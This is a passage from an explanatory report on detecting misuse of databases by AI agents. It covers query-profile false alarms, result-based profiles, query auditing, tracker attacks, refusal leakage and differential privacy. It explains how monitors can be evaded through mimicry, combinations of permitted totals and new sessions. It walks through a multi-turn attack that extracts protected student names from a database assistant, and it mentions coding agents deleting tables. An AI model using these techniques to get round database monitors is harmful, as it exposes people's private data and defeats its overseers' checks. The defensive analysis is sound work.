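| 1.65% | Costante and colleagues, before corrections | 16,500 | 0.06% | 1,376 |
| 0.05% | Costante and colleagues, after seven corrections | 500 | 2% | 43 |
| 0.01% | The "usable" rate | 100 | 9% | 9 |

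At a false positive rate of 1.65%, the company would need well over a hundred analysts to find ten harmful queries. At 0.05% it would need five or six. At 0.01% one person could just about keep up, but ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless queries.

One million queries a day is also modest for a large organisation. *Quantitatively Measuring Privacy in Interactive Query Settings Within RDBMS Framework* cites a count of about 17 million SQL queries in 19 hours at a major US bank. With 17 million queries and still only ten harmful ones, precision at the "usable" rate would fall from 9% to 0.6%.

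The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every query as a separate alarm. An officer can often deal with thousands of related alarms at once, as the corrections at the IT company showed, so the workload depends mostly on how many different causes of alarm appear each day. The ten harmful queries may also belong to a single theft, in which case catching one of them is enough.

Grouping could work poorly for agents. It helps if the same new behaviour keeps recurring, as it does when an employee starts a new project. If an agent reads a different combination of tables for each request, there may be new causes every day. (The discussion of SQL firewalls returns to how much agents' queries vary.) Some of the histograms would also be less useful, because an agent may work at any hour and always connect from the same server.

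Shared service accounts make query profiles less reliable. If ten agents use one login, the system builds a single profile for all of them. A table that the billing agent reads every morning then counts as normal for the marketing agent too, so the detector misses the kind of misuse it is meant to catch. Profiles probably can't work at all unless each agent has its own login.

### A detector built on a language model

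More recent detectors use a language model to read the SQL. *Leveraging Large Language Models for SQL Behavior-Based Database Intrusion Detection* (Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, 2025) describes a two-part system. It uses DistilBERT, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its content.

One part looks for queries unlike anything the database's users normally send, in order to catch outsiders who don't know the company's habits. It turns each query into 768 numbers, gives these to three standard outlier detectors and averages their scores. The test examples included DROP TABLE and queries that read sensitive columns. Shlezinger and colleagues show graphs in which the abnormal queries score higher, but they give no detection or false positive rate for this part.

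The other part predicts which user or group sent a query, much as Kamra's classifier did. It raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong, or if it is right but the model is less confident than usual for that user. On short queries with the most training data, the DistilBERT version had a precision of 0.97 and a detection rate of 0.98. On long queries with the least training data, its precision was only 0.34 and its detection rate 0.43.

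The precision of 0.97 can't be compared directly with the much lower figures in the table above, because Shlezinger and colleagues trained their models on balanced data and don't report a false positive rate. If half of the test queries had been abnormal, a precision of 0.97 and a detection rate of 0.98 would imply a false positive rate of about 3%. At one million queries a day, ten of them harmful, that rate would produce 30,000 false alarms and a precision of about 0.03%.

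The data were also much tidier than a company's log. Shlezinger and colleagues generated them from two databases, each with three groups of users. In the smaller one, HR staff, finance staff and database administrators had about 100 distinct queries each. The researchers replaced specific values with question marks, then removed each user's duplicate queries. That is a reasonable way to teach a model the structure of SQL, but it discards how often someone ran a query, so a call-centre worker who suddenly opened thousands of customer records would look normal.

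A related problem is that small tests cannot measure very low false-alarm rates. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with conventional security tools on logs from individual computers. Meta's Llama detected 45 of 51 anomalous scenarios, while the conventional tool Wazuh detected 16. But the test included only 24 normal scenarios, and Llama raised false alarms on two of them. Even one false alarm in 24 cases is a rate of 4.2%. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Of the tests described here, only the one at the IT company was large enough to measure rates that low.

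### Many queries never reach the detector

All of these calculations assume that the detector receives every query, but in busy databases it often doesn't. *Sampling High Throughput Data for Anomaly Detection of Data-Base Activity* (Grushka-Cohen, Sofer and colleagues, 2016) describes systems that handle up to 100,000 transactions a second, too many for a monitoring product to practically store. Security officers therefore write policies that say which transactions to keep, and they concentrate on the users they consider risky.

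A later simulation suggests that this is a poor way to find anomalies. In *Diversifying Database Activity Monitoring with Bandits*, Grushka-Cohen, Biller and colleagues (2019) simulated 200 users over 3,000 periods, with enough capacity to log 10% of the users at a time. Sometimes a user's behaviour changed, as it might after someone stole their password. They compared several ways of choosing whom to log, and measured how many anomalies each found relative to a complete log.

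Logging the same high-risk users throughout found only 8% of the anomalies, because the system never logged anyone else. Logging users chosen at random found 88%, but it used most of the capacity on harmless activity and recorded only 26% of the risk that an ideal selection would have recorded. Splitting the capacity, with 80% for the riskiest users and 20% for random ones, found 67% of the anomalies and recorded 86% of that risk.

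Random sampling did so well partly because each simulated incident lasted 200 to 300 periods. A monitor that logs a random tenth of users each period will log the compromised user about 20 to 30 times during such an incident. If an agent deletes a table with one statement, the monitor has only a 10% chance of logging it. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting slow theft than the deletions in the previous section.

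Sampling also weakens the main argument for monitoring agents at the database, because a sampled log may not contain the harmful statement. One solution would be to log everything from the agents' accounts and sample only the rest, provided that agents have their own accounts and don't generate most of the traffic.

Grushka-Cohen and colleagues used simulated data for practical reasons. Real logs contain only the activity someone chose to keep, and companies are reluctant to share them. The logs also rarely mark which activity was harmful, and finding out would require investigating each suspicious event. According to the 2016 paper, organisations also prefer not to admit attacks on their databases. The same obstacles probably explain why Kamra and Costante had to create their own harmful queries.

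### What analysts do with the alarms

Alarms usually go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's systems and decides which warnings to investigate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The 99% figure is one person's estimate and covers security tools in general, but 14 of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

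The interviews also revealed that "false positive" covers two kinds of alarm. Sometimes the tool is wrong. One SOC had a customer that sold an item called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a SQL attack. More often, according to the analysts, the tool has correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. They call these alarms benign triggers.

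Almost all the false alarms from histogram profiles are benign triggers. The system correctly detected that Sally had never read the "disease" column before. A more accurate model of SQL would not remove this alarm, because the missing information is about Sally's job. For an agent, the missing information would be the request it was working on, which the database log doesn't normally contain.

Organisational changes also cause benign triggers. One analyst described a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desk didn't know about it. A company that connects a new agent to its database without telling the analysts should expect similar benign triggers.

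The best measurements come from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring between 2018 and 2022. The nine-member security operations centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. These were network alerts, and the centre is unusually open to outside users, so the proportions may well differ for databases. But the figures make a precision of 0.06% seem less likely to be an artefact of the arithmetic.

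Although the system raised many network alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from them.

Analysts also misjudge some of the alarms they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms from a SOC to 12 of its employees, who judged 83% of them correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. If analysts were equally accurate on the 510 daily alarms in the 0.05% example, they would dismiss about two of the ten harmful queries and pursue about 85 harmless ones.

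Alahmadi and colleagues describe how the retailer Target ignored an alarm about the 2013 theft of its customers' card data. Its new malware detector, part of a $1.6 million purchase, detected the theft, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Many SOCs also switch off automatic responses, because they don't trust tools with so many false alarms to make decisions that could interrupt the business. A high false positive rate therefore also makes operators less likely to let a database monitor block queries, and blocking was needed to stop the fast deletions by coding agents.

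### No test on agents' queries yet

Nobody appears to have published a test of these user or role profiles on SQL from AI agents. Research on agent logs has mostly examined other kinds of records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, but it looked for records made while the agent runs, usually by software built into the agent or placed around its tools. That definition excludes a database's own audit log.

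The closest research builds profiles of agents' tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal sequence of steps for an agent, such as one that sorts patients at a clinic, and checks new runs against it. It did better overall than several large language models on its own benchmark. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) examines agents' MCP calls and reviews earlier detectors. One earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agents' activity, raised an alarm on 66.7% of harmless data. Profiles of agents can evidently have the same problem that Kamra and colleagues had.

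Researchers have also tested fixed rules on SQL written by language models. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) tests a check that rejects any query containing a listed sensitive field, using queries from a Llama model. The SQL parser in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* blocked two requests in nine round trips, both for valid reasons. Neither system learns what is normal for a particular agent, so these results don't show how well a learned query profile would work on one.

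*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a behavioural detection system that Salesforce uses on agents in production. The system monitors what agents do when they carry out a task, without reading customers' prompts, and reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. It does not use profiles of SQL queries. Even if every alert were false, false alerts would amount to well below 0.01% of prompts, and a small team could easily handle them. The alert count doesn't measure how much misuse the system missed.

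Google sells a product closer to database monitoring. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists audit logs from two of its database services, BigQuery and Cloud SQL, among the sources the product searches for attempts to steal data. A separate product, described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, requires customers to record the agent's prompts and responses, so it relies partly on text that the model writes.

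A company could set up a useful test on agents without much difficulty. It would give each agent its own login and record all of its queries for three months. It would build the profiles from the first month, let an officer correct them during the second, and count the false alarms in the third. Someone who knows the agents' usual work would also have to plant harmful queries that resemble it, because queries for other people's passwords are too easy to catch.

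## Judging queries by the data they return: a university admissions database

In the simulated hospital, the histogram profiles missed every query for HIV patients' records because the wording of those queries was normal for a doctor. Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues had already argued in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* (2010) that a query's wording is a poor guide to what the user wants. They proposed profiling the rows a query returns instead, and tested this on a university's graduate admissions database.

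### Same wording, different rows

Their first example uses a table of products:

```
SELECT product_name, product_id FROM product
WHERE cost = 100 AND weight > 80;

SELECT product_name, product_id FROM product
WHERE cost > 100 AND weight = 80;
```

One query returns products that cost exactly 100 and the other returns products that cost more than 100, so no product can appear in both results. But Kamra's method ignores operators and values, so it records the same command, table and columns for both queries.

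Queries with different wording can also return the same data. If someone adds `AND product_name IS NOT NULL` to the first query, the rows stay the same as long as every product has a name, but the condition now includes a third column. Mathew and colleagues expect most wording-based detectors to flag this version, which seems too strong a claim for the detectors in the previous section. Kamra's classifier raises an alarm only if the extra column makes another role more likely, and the histograms do so only if the new wording contains a value missing from the user's profile.

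Looking at the returned rows avoids a problem that limits how much reading the SQL more carefully would help. To ignore harmless rewording, a program has to decide whether two queries always return the same rows. This is NP-complete even for simple queries that join conditions with AND, so the work can grow very quickly with the length of the query. For queries with negation it is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case.

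Judging queries by the data they return should suit AI agents, which may word the same request differently each time, because rewording alone doesn't change the profile of the returned data.

### Reducing a result to a few numbers

Result sets vary in size, so the method reduces each one to a list of numbers whose length depends only on the columns in the database. For each numeric column, the list includes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of spread). For each text column, it includes the number of values and the number of distinct values.

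Take an invented table of six applicants:

| Name | Reviewer | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Ana | Lee | 62 |
| Ben | Lee | 70 |
| Carla | Lee | 78 |
| Dev | Novak | 61 |
| Emma | Novak | 71 |
| Farid | Novak | 78 |

Lee's usual query is `SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE reviewer = 'Lee'`. The first row below is its summary, followed by the summaries for Novak's applicants and for the whole `applicants` table.

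| Result | Names | Distinct names | Min. score | Max. score | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lee's applicants | 3 | 3 | 62 | 78 | 70 | 70 | 8.0 |
| Novak's applicants | 3 | 3 | 61 | 78 | 70 | 71 | 8.5 |
| All applicants | 6 | 6 | 61 | 78 | 70 | 70.5 | 7.4 |

The number of names shows that someone has read the whole table. If the query had selected only scores, the summary would contain no count, because numeric columns don't produce one. The first two summaries are nearly the same even though they describe different people.

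### Which method should catch what

Mathew and colleagues sort unusual queries by how their wording and results differ from those of normal queries. In the table below, the normal query lists the types of all products that cost less than 100. The last two columns give the researchers' expectations.

| Difference from the normal query | Example | Check on wording | Check on returned data |
|---|---|---|---|
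| Different columns and rows | Lists costs instead of types | Catches it | Catches it |
| Same columns, different rows, different wording | Adds a condition on another column | Catches it | Catches it |
| Same columns, different rows, similar wording | Asks for a cost of 100 or more | Misses it | Catches it |
| Same columns and rows, same meaning, different wording | Adds a condition that is always true | False alarm | No alarm |
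| Same columns and rows, different meaning | Drops the cost condition when every product costs less than 100 | Catches it | Misses it |

The third row shows the main reason for the method. A small change to a routine query, such as a reversed comparison, can make it return a lot of data that the user doesn't normally read.

### The admissions tests

The database belonged to GradVote, a web application that a university used to handle graduate admissions. It had 20 tables and 39 views (stored queries that behave like tables), and its users included the chair, faculty and staff. The researchers had tens of thousands of real queries, each labelled with a user and a role. Their monitor, QStatProfiler, sat between GradVote and the database and summarized each query's result as 1,638 numbers.

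In the first test, a harmful query was an ordinary query sent under the wrong role, much as in Kamra's experiment. The researchers trained four standard algorithms on 1,000 queries and tested them on 300. They compared the summaries with all three versions of Kamra's features. The figures below are the share of queries each approach assigned to the correct role, using whichever algorithm and version worked best.

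| Roles to tell apart | Wording | Returned data (all rows) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chair and faculty | 88.0% | 96.3% |
| Chair and staff | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Faculty and staff | 95.7% | 99.0% |

Summaries of the returned data did better overall than features of the query's wording, but the results depended heavily on the algorithm. With naive Bayes, the summaries separated faculty from staff only 58.7% of the time, compared with 93% for the best wording features.

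The second test covered the harder case, in which queries have similar wording but return different rows. The log contained no known examples, so the researchers made some by changing operators and constants in normal queries. Kamra's features leave out those details, so the wording check was bound to do badly. The test may also have been easy for the check on returned data. In the one example printed in the paper, the original query asks for applicants whose review status equals two different values at once. No row can satisfy that, so the altered query, which accepts either value, would stand out as soon as it returned anything.

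The researchers tried two detectors. One measures the overall distance between a new summary and the centre of a user's past summaries. The other checks each number in the summary separately and treats it as unusual if it is more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. They also tested summaries of only the first few rows or a few random rows.

| Data used | Overall distance: detected | Overall distance: false positives | Separate numbers: detected | Separate numbers: false positives |
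|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wording only (middle version) | 26.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All rows | 83.9% | 10.5% | 87% | 22.6% |
| First 20 rows | 12% | 3.9% | 87% | 26% |
| 20 random rows | 67.7% | 6.5% | 87% | 15% |
| First 10 rows | 6.4% | 3.9% | 87% | 23.8% |
| First 5 rows | 6.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 23.8% |
| 5 random rows | 35.4% | 6.6% | 64.5% | 20.4% |

The returned data clearly showed changes that were not apparent from the queries' wording. But the percentages fit a test set of only about 31 harmful queries, of which the better detector caught 27. With so few queries, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

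The false alarms are a more serious problem. Even the best version with 87% detection flagged 15% of harmless queries. That is far above the 1.65% that Costante and colleagues measured at the IT company, although the databases differ too much for a direct comparison. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are too high.

Checking many numbers separately probably contributes to this. If a harmless summary contained 50 independent, normally distributed numbers, there would be about a 13% chance (1 − 0.9973⁵⁰) that at least one fell more than three standard deviations from the mean. Real summaries don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a long list still gives a harmless query many chances to look unusual. The distance detector has the opposite weakness, because it can miss one extreme number among hundreds of normal ones.

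The paper reports no test on harmlessly reworded queries, where checking the returned data should reduce false alarms. That would be the most useful test for agents, because an agent would write much more varied SQL than the web forms GradVote's users mostly worked through.

### Does evading the check gain anything?

Mathew and colleagues argue that insiders gain little by evading detection, because to avoid an alarm they have to obtain results statistically similar to those they could have obtained legitimately.

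In the invented example, if Lee reads Novak's applicants, the summary barely changes, but Lee learns three names and scores that Lee had no reason to see. This happens because the method compares statistics, and two groups of people can have similar statistics. The problem is worse for text columns, because the summary records one value and one distinct value whether a diagnosis is flu or HIV. The researchers considered adding a yes-or-no feature for each category, which would tell the two apart, but decided that it could make the summaries too long.

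Their own taxonomy contains another exception. A user who drops the cost condition and gets the same rows as before has learned that every product costs less than 100. They consider this rare and hard to exploit on purpose, which is probably right for a single query. (Combining the answers to several queries is a different matter.)

A curious employee can also evade the check without planning to. *Database Anomalous Activities Detection and Quantification*, by Costante, Vavilis and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital doctor who looks up a colleague's record to see whether the colleague has AIDS, or a famous singer's record to find the singer's room number. Each lookup returns one patient's record, as the doctor's normal work does. Anomaly detection in general is also known to be vulnerable to deliberate imitation of normal behaviour, which Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan (2020) call a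 mimicry attack in *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)*.

A detector can keep the values of a few sensitive columns instead of just counting them. In their hospital test, Costante and colleagues added the disease, the patient's ID and the size of the result to the profiles. They then caught most of the queries for HIV patients' records, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.09% to 1.41%. This worked because none of the doctors in the simulation normally treated patients with HIV, and they expected to catch fewer of these queries if one did.

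Many agents would be in that doctor's position. A hospital's records assistant may open HIV patients' files every day for the doctors who treat them, and an admissions agent may have to read every application. Varied work also widens the limits. If an agent's queries return 100 names on average with a standard deviation of 150, a three-standard-deviation rule flags only results with more than 550 names.

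The harm may also come from a simple mistake. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which an agent looks for a patient called Joyce, can't find her records and returns Jake's. A summary of the result would probably look fine. A monitor can detect the error only if it is told which patient the user asked for.

### The query has to run first

The method summarises the data a query returns, so it can't be used until the database has returned some. That is too late for a DELETE or DROP TABLE, which normally returns no rows to summarise anyway. The method therefore wouldn't have helped with the deletions by coding agents.

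For reads, Mathew and colleagues reply that the database would have run the query anyway and that a separate machine can calculate the summary. This answers the objection about computing load but doesn't prevent the disclosure. QStatProfiler only observed the traffic, so an agent would have the rows by the time an alarm went off and could already have passed them to another tool. A proxy could instead hold the first 10 or 20 rows until it had judged them, and the test suggests that this many rows would be enough for the detector that checks numbers separately.

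Many GradVote queries sorted their results, and the first 20 rows of a sorted list can be very different from the rest, which is why the distance detector's rate fell from 84% to 12%. Mathew and colleagues suggest running a second copy of each query in a standard order and judging its results. But a database often has to find all the matching rows before it can return the first sorted one, so the second copy could take as much computation as the original.

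*DBSAFE* (Sallam, Bertino and colleagues, 2015) judges a query before it runs, using the database's own estimates of how many rows each step will produce. Databases make these estimates to choose an efficient plan, and DBSAFE uses them to record whether a query will return a small, medium or large part of each table, with the boundaries at one third and two thirds. This can reveal an attempt to copy a whole table before any data leaves. The categories are coarse, so a query for 300,000 rows of a million-row table still counts as small. The estimates also don't show whose rows the query would return.

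Sallam and colleagues tested DBSAFE for several weeks in 2014 on a database with the structure of a government medical database and artificial data. One team tried to steal data while another defended it. The defenders recognised none of the thefts without DBSAFE. DBSAFE gave them many correct alarms, but its false positive rate was about 32% with one classifier and 70% with the other. Sallam and colleagues attribute the false positives to the training log, which lacked many of the columns that normal queries read.

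Profiles of returned data have two further problems when the database user is an agent. Mathew and colleagues assume that the database doesn't change, so new applications or revised scores can make an old profile wrong. Their summary of the returned data also doesn't cover calculated columns, such as an average score per country, which an agent writing reports would use all the time.

An alternative is to state in advance which rows may contribute to an answer. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a system that adds such a rule to each query, so that the database checks it while calculating the result. For example, a rule can forbid an agent serving customer A from using customer B's data. The system can remove any output row that breaks the rule before the agent receives it. On five database engines, a simple rule added almost no running time on average.

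For the admissions database, a rule could limit each answer to applicants assigned to the reviewer who made the request. Lee would get data only on Lee's applicants, and Novak only on Novak's, even if one agent worked for both reviewers and had permission to read every row. The database would need the reviewer's identity from a source the agent can't change, and somebody would have to write the rule and keep the assignments up to date. The system checks each query separately, so it can't yet limit what an agent learns over a whole session.

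## Auditing a series of queries for what they reveal together

Suppose a company lets an agent report total pay for any group of at least five people, but forbids it to reveal anyone's individual salary. The sales team has six members, and one of them, Priya, joined in 2026. The agent sends two queries:

```
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE team = 'sales';
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE team = 'sales' AND hired < '2026-01-01';
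```

The whole team earns $372,000 and the five older members earn $310,000, so Priya earns $62,000.

Both groups are large enough, so the company's rule permits both queries. Both would probably also fit a profile of single queries, since an HR agent routinely adds up salaries. The agent could easily run them without intending any harm, for a report on how hiring has affected the payroll, and anyone who reads the report could do the subtraction.

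In query auditing, an offline auditor looks for this kind of disclosure in queries that the database has already answered, while an online auditor checks each query before the database answers it and refuses the query if the answer would complete a disclosure.

### An exact test for totals

For totals, the auditor's problem has a neat solution. Write each query as a list with one position per person, with a 1 for everyone it includes and a 0 for everyone else. Priya is in the last position:

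```
whole team:          (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
joined before 2026:  (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
difference:          (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
```

The difference contains only Priya, so the difference between the answers is her salary. The general rule is that the answers reveal a person's salary exactly when some combination of the queries leaves that person alone. In symbols, let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the salaries, let *q*₁ to *qₜ* be the lists for the answered queries, and let *eⱼ* be the list with a 1 for person *j* and 0 for everyone else. The asker can work out *xⱼ* if and only if there are numbers *c*₁ to *cₜ* such that

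*eⱼ* = *c*₁*q*₁ + … + *cₜqₜ*.

If such numbers exist, the same combination of the answers gives *xⱼ*. If they don't, it follows from linear algebra that a different value of *xⱼ*, with other salaries adjusted to compensate, would produce the same answers, so the asker can't determine *xⱼ* from them. An online auditor can run this test before every answer with the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations.

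The rule also limits how many new totals agents can get. With *n* people, any *n* totals, none of which can be calculated from the others, reveal everybody's salary, so the auditor can allow at most *n* − 1 of them. At a company with 10,000 employees, agents that ask for 1,000 new totals a day would reach the limit within ten days. After that, the auditor could allow only totals that can be calculated from earlier answers.

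This test assumes that the answers are exact, the salaries stay the same, the auditor has every query the asker has sent, and the asker knows nothing else about the salaries. But databases change constantly. If the agent runs the same query for the team total in March and April, and Priya joined in between, the difference between the two totals reveals her pay. An auditor that reads only the SQL would miss this, so it also needs a record of how the data changed.

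The test also covers only exact disclosure, and it assumes that a salary could be any number. Suppose instead that the column records whether a patient has HIV, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the total for three patients is 3, all three have it, even though no combination of the queries isolates a single patient.

### Minimum group sizes

A simpler safeguard is to refuse any query about a small group. It also has to refuse queries about very large groups, because otherwise the asker could subtract the result for "everyone except Priya" from the result for "everyone". In a database of *n* people, it therefore allows only queries about groups with between *k* and *n* − *k* members.

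Denning, Denning and Schwartz proved in *The Tracker* (1979) that this rule doesn't work in general. If the database contains one suitable group of medium size, an asker can calculate every count or total that the rule forbids from others that it allows. They called such a group a general tracker. Let *q*(*C*) be the total for a group *C* with fewer than *k* members, let *T* be a group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, and let *T*′ be everyone outside *T*. Then

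*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or *T*′) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(*T*′).

The two positive terms count everyone once and the members of *C* a second time. The two negative terms remove everyone once, leaving only the members of *C*. All four groups are an allowed size. The theorem assumes that answers are exact, that the asker can join conditions with OR, and that *k* is at most a quarter of *n*, since otherwise no group could be the right size to serve as *T*.

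Raising the minimum size doesn't help much unless the company raises it so far that few useful queries remain. The rule fails because it judges each query separately, as most database monitors do.

### When a refusal gives away the answer

An online auditor has a different problem, which is that its refusals can reveal data. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, credits Nissim with an example that combines a sum and a maximum. The version below uses salaries.

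Suppose an asker knows that three people earn $150,000 in total and requests the highest of the three salaries. A naive auditor looks up the true answer and refuses only if it would reveal somebody's pay. If the highest salary were $70,000, the auditor would give it, because the asker still wouldn't know who earned it. But if the highest salary is $50,000, all three must earn $50,000, so the auditor refuses. An asker who knows how the auditor works can infer all three salaries from the refusal.

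Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim described this flaw in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) and proposed a remedy. Their auditor never looks at the true answer to the new question when it decides whether to refuse. It uses only the questions so far and the answers the asker already has:

decision = *g*(*q*₁, …, *qₜ*₊₁, *a*₁, …, *aₜ*).

The asker could calculate *g* without help, which is why they call the auditor simulatable. A refusal therefore tells the asker nothing new about the data *x*:

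P(*x* | history, refusal) = P(*x* | history).

The result holds for any data, but it assumes that the asker has the whole history that the auditor uses. In the salary example, such an auditor would always refuse to give the maximum after giving the total, because any total could come from three equal salaries. It would refuse even when the true maximum is $70,000 and disclosing it would be harmless. These extra refusals are false positives, and the proof requires them.

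The exact test for totals is already simulatable, because it uses the lists of people and ignores the salaries. For maximum queries, Kenthapadi and colleagues gave an auditor that prevents exact disclosure. They also showed how to audit totals under a stricter definition that covers partial disclosure, where the answers make it much more or less likely that a salary falls within some narrow range. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed an auditor that handles mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations, and its refusals don't leak information either.

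For database monitoring, this matters mostly when a company turns on blocking. A proxy that inspects the rows a query returns and then withholds some of them has the same flaw as the naive auditor, because its refusals can reveal information about the data. Agents often retry after an error, so an agent could collect many such refusals during an ordinary task. A monitor that only records can't leak information through refusals, but it detects a disclosure only after the agent has the answer.

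### How much noise is enough?

A database can answer every query with a small error instead of refusing some queries. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) asked how large the errors must be to protect privacy. Their database is a column of *n* zeros and ones, which could record whether each patient has a disease. Each query counts the patients with the disease in any chosen set, and the database may change the count by up to *E*.

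A small error in each answer protects little if the asker can put every possible question. Suppose the asker finds any column of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within *E*. Some patients may have a 1 in this reconstruction but a 0 in the real data. The reported count for that set of patients is within *E* of both the reconstructed count and the real count, so those two counts differ by at most 2*E*. Since the real count is zero, the set contains at most 2*E* patients. The same limit applies to patients with a 0 in the reconstruction and a 1 in the real data, so the reconstruction is wrong about at most 4*E* patients. With 10,000 patients and an error of up to 100, it would be right about at least 96% of them.

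No real asker could send 2ⁿ questions, but the main theorem needs far fewer. In words, if the error is always much smaller than √*n*, an efficient program can recover almost the whole column. In symbols, if

|reported(*q*) − true(*q*)| ≤ *E* for every question *q*, with *E* = *o*(√*n*),

then a program that runs in polynomial time recovers all but *o*(*n*) of the *n* entries. The program needs about *n*(log *n*)² questions about randomly chosen sets, which for 10,000 patients is on the order of a million. The company in the earlier example receives that many agent queries in about a day, though an agent doing normal work would rarely ask about random sets of patients.

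Dinur and Nissim also show that less noise, about √*T*, can protect the data when an asker is limited to *T* steps of computation. Limiting the number of queries is therefore useful in itself, provided that an agent can't get around the limit by starting a new session.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues continued this line of research with noise calibrated to the question. If one person's record can change the true answer *f*(*x*) by at most Δ, the database adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale Δ/ε. The guarantee, now known as differential privacy, is that any set of possible answers *S* is almost as likely whether or not that person's record changes:

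P(answer in *S* | *x*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(answer in *S* | *x*′).

Here *x* and *x*′ are any two databases that differ in one record, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the asker already knows, but it weakens with each answer. If each of *t* answers has a guarantee of ε, together they have a guarantee of only *t*ε. A company therefore has to set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when it is reached, or add more noise to each answer.

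With salaries of up to $200,000 and ε = 1, the average error in a total is $200,000. An error that size would make the sales team's total of $372,000 useless, but it would change a $620 million payroll total by only about 0.03%.

*SAFENLIDB* shows the trade-off in an experiment on database assistants. With reference SQL, noise changed the numerical results on one test set by an average of 10.08 at ε = 0.1 and 1.04 at ε = 1. These figures are very close to 1/ε, as the theory predicts when one person can change the answer by at most 1. The noisy answers scored zero for accuracy because they never matched the true result exactly. That scoring is fair for an agent that pays salaries or looks up a patient's dose, though it seems harsh for a headcount of 4,000 that is off by one. Much of what companies want agents to do requires exact records, so they can't add noise to the data for that work.

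Permissions don't solve the problem either. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork points out that publishing accurate statistics while protecting individuals would be hard even with perfect control over who can access the data and for what purpose.

### Queries that return rows

Most of the theory covers totals, counts and maxima, but agents also read individual rows. Earlier work examined whether a single SQL query reveals forbidden information, and Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) extended it to batches of queries. They compared semantic auditing, under which a batch is suspicious if it revealed forbidden information from the data actually in the database, with syntactic auditing, under which it is suspicious if it could have done so for some possible contents of the database. They considered syntactic auditing more desirable but proved that it is NP-hard, so no known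 method can do it quickly in every case. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for semantic auditing.

*Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) describes a form of audit that would suit an investigation after a leak. The auditor has a description of the data that should have stayed confidential, the batch of answered queries and a definition of what makes queries suspicious. The paper examines a range of definitions, because those that are meant to catch more can be harder to check. An investigator with a complete log could use a definition that is too slow to apply before every answer.

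An agent can sometimes infer protected data without querying the column that holds it. If a company hides salaries but lets an agent read job grades and the pay scale, the agent can often work out the salaries. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with such dependencies between columns. It finds that earlier methods either refuse the queries that would leak or prevent only exact reconstruction of the hidden value. Its own standard, full deniability, requires that queries reveal nothing about the hidden value. To apply any of these methods, the auditor has to know about the dependency, in this case that job grades determine pay.

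### Language-model assistants over several turns

*SAFENLIDB* (November 2025) tests whether language models and simpler checks can recognise such combinations. The assistants in the test turn a user's questions into SQL. Each database comes with a rule in plain English, such as one forbidding access to the names or IDs of students with learning disabilities. In one type of attack, a user asks for the names of all students and then for the names of students without a disability. The names that appear only in the first list are those of the students with a disability.

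The researchers generated their data with a language model, Llama 3 70B. They began with 2,000 synthetic databases, wrote a privacy rule for each and produced 28,883 training examples with one to three questions apiece. They made a test set of 540 examples, called ShieldSQL, in the same way, and four computer science students checked it by hand. ShieldSQL covers nine types of attack and includes harmless sequences, with an average of just under two questions per example. The researchers also used an older test set from *SecureSQL*, by Song, Liu and colleagues. Most of its 932 examples contain only one question.

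They compared three checks that examine the SQL for the current question together with the SQL from earlier turns:

- The static check makes a list of the sensitive columns and values named in the rule. It refuses if any of them appears in the text of any query in the conversation.
- The executed-result check runs all the queries and refuses if the results contain anything on that list.
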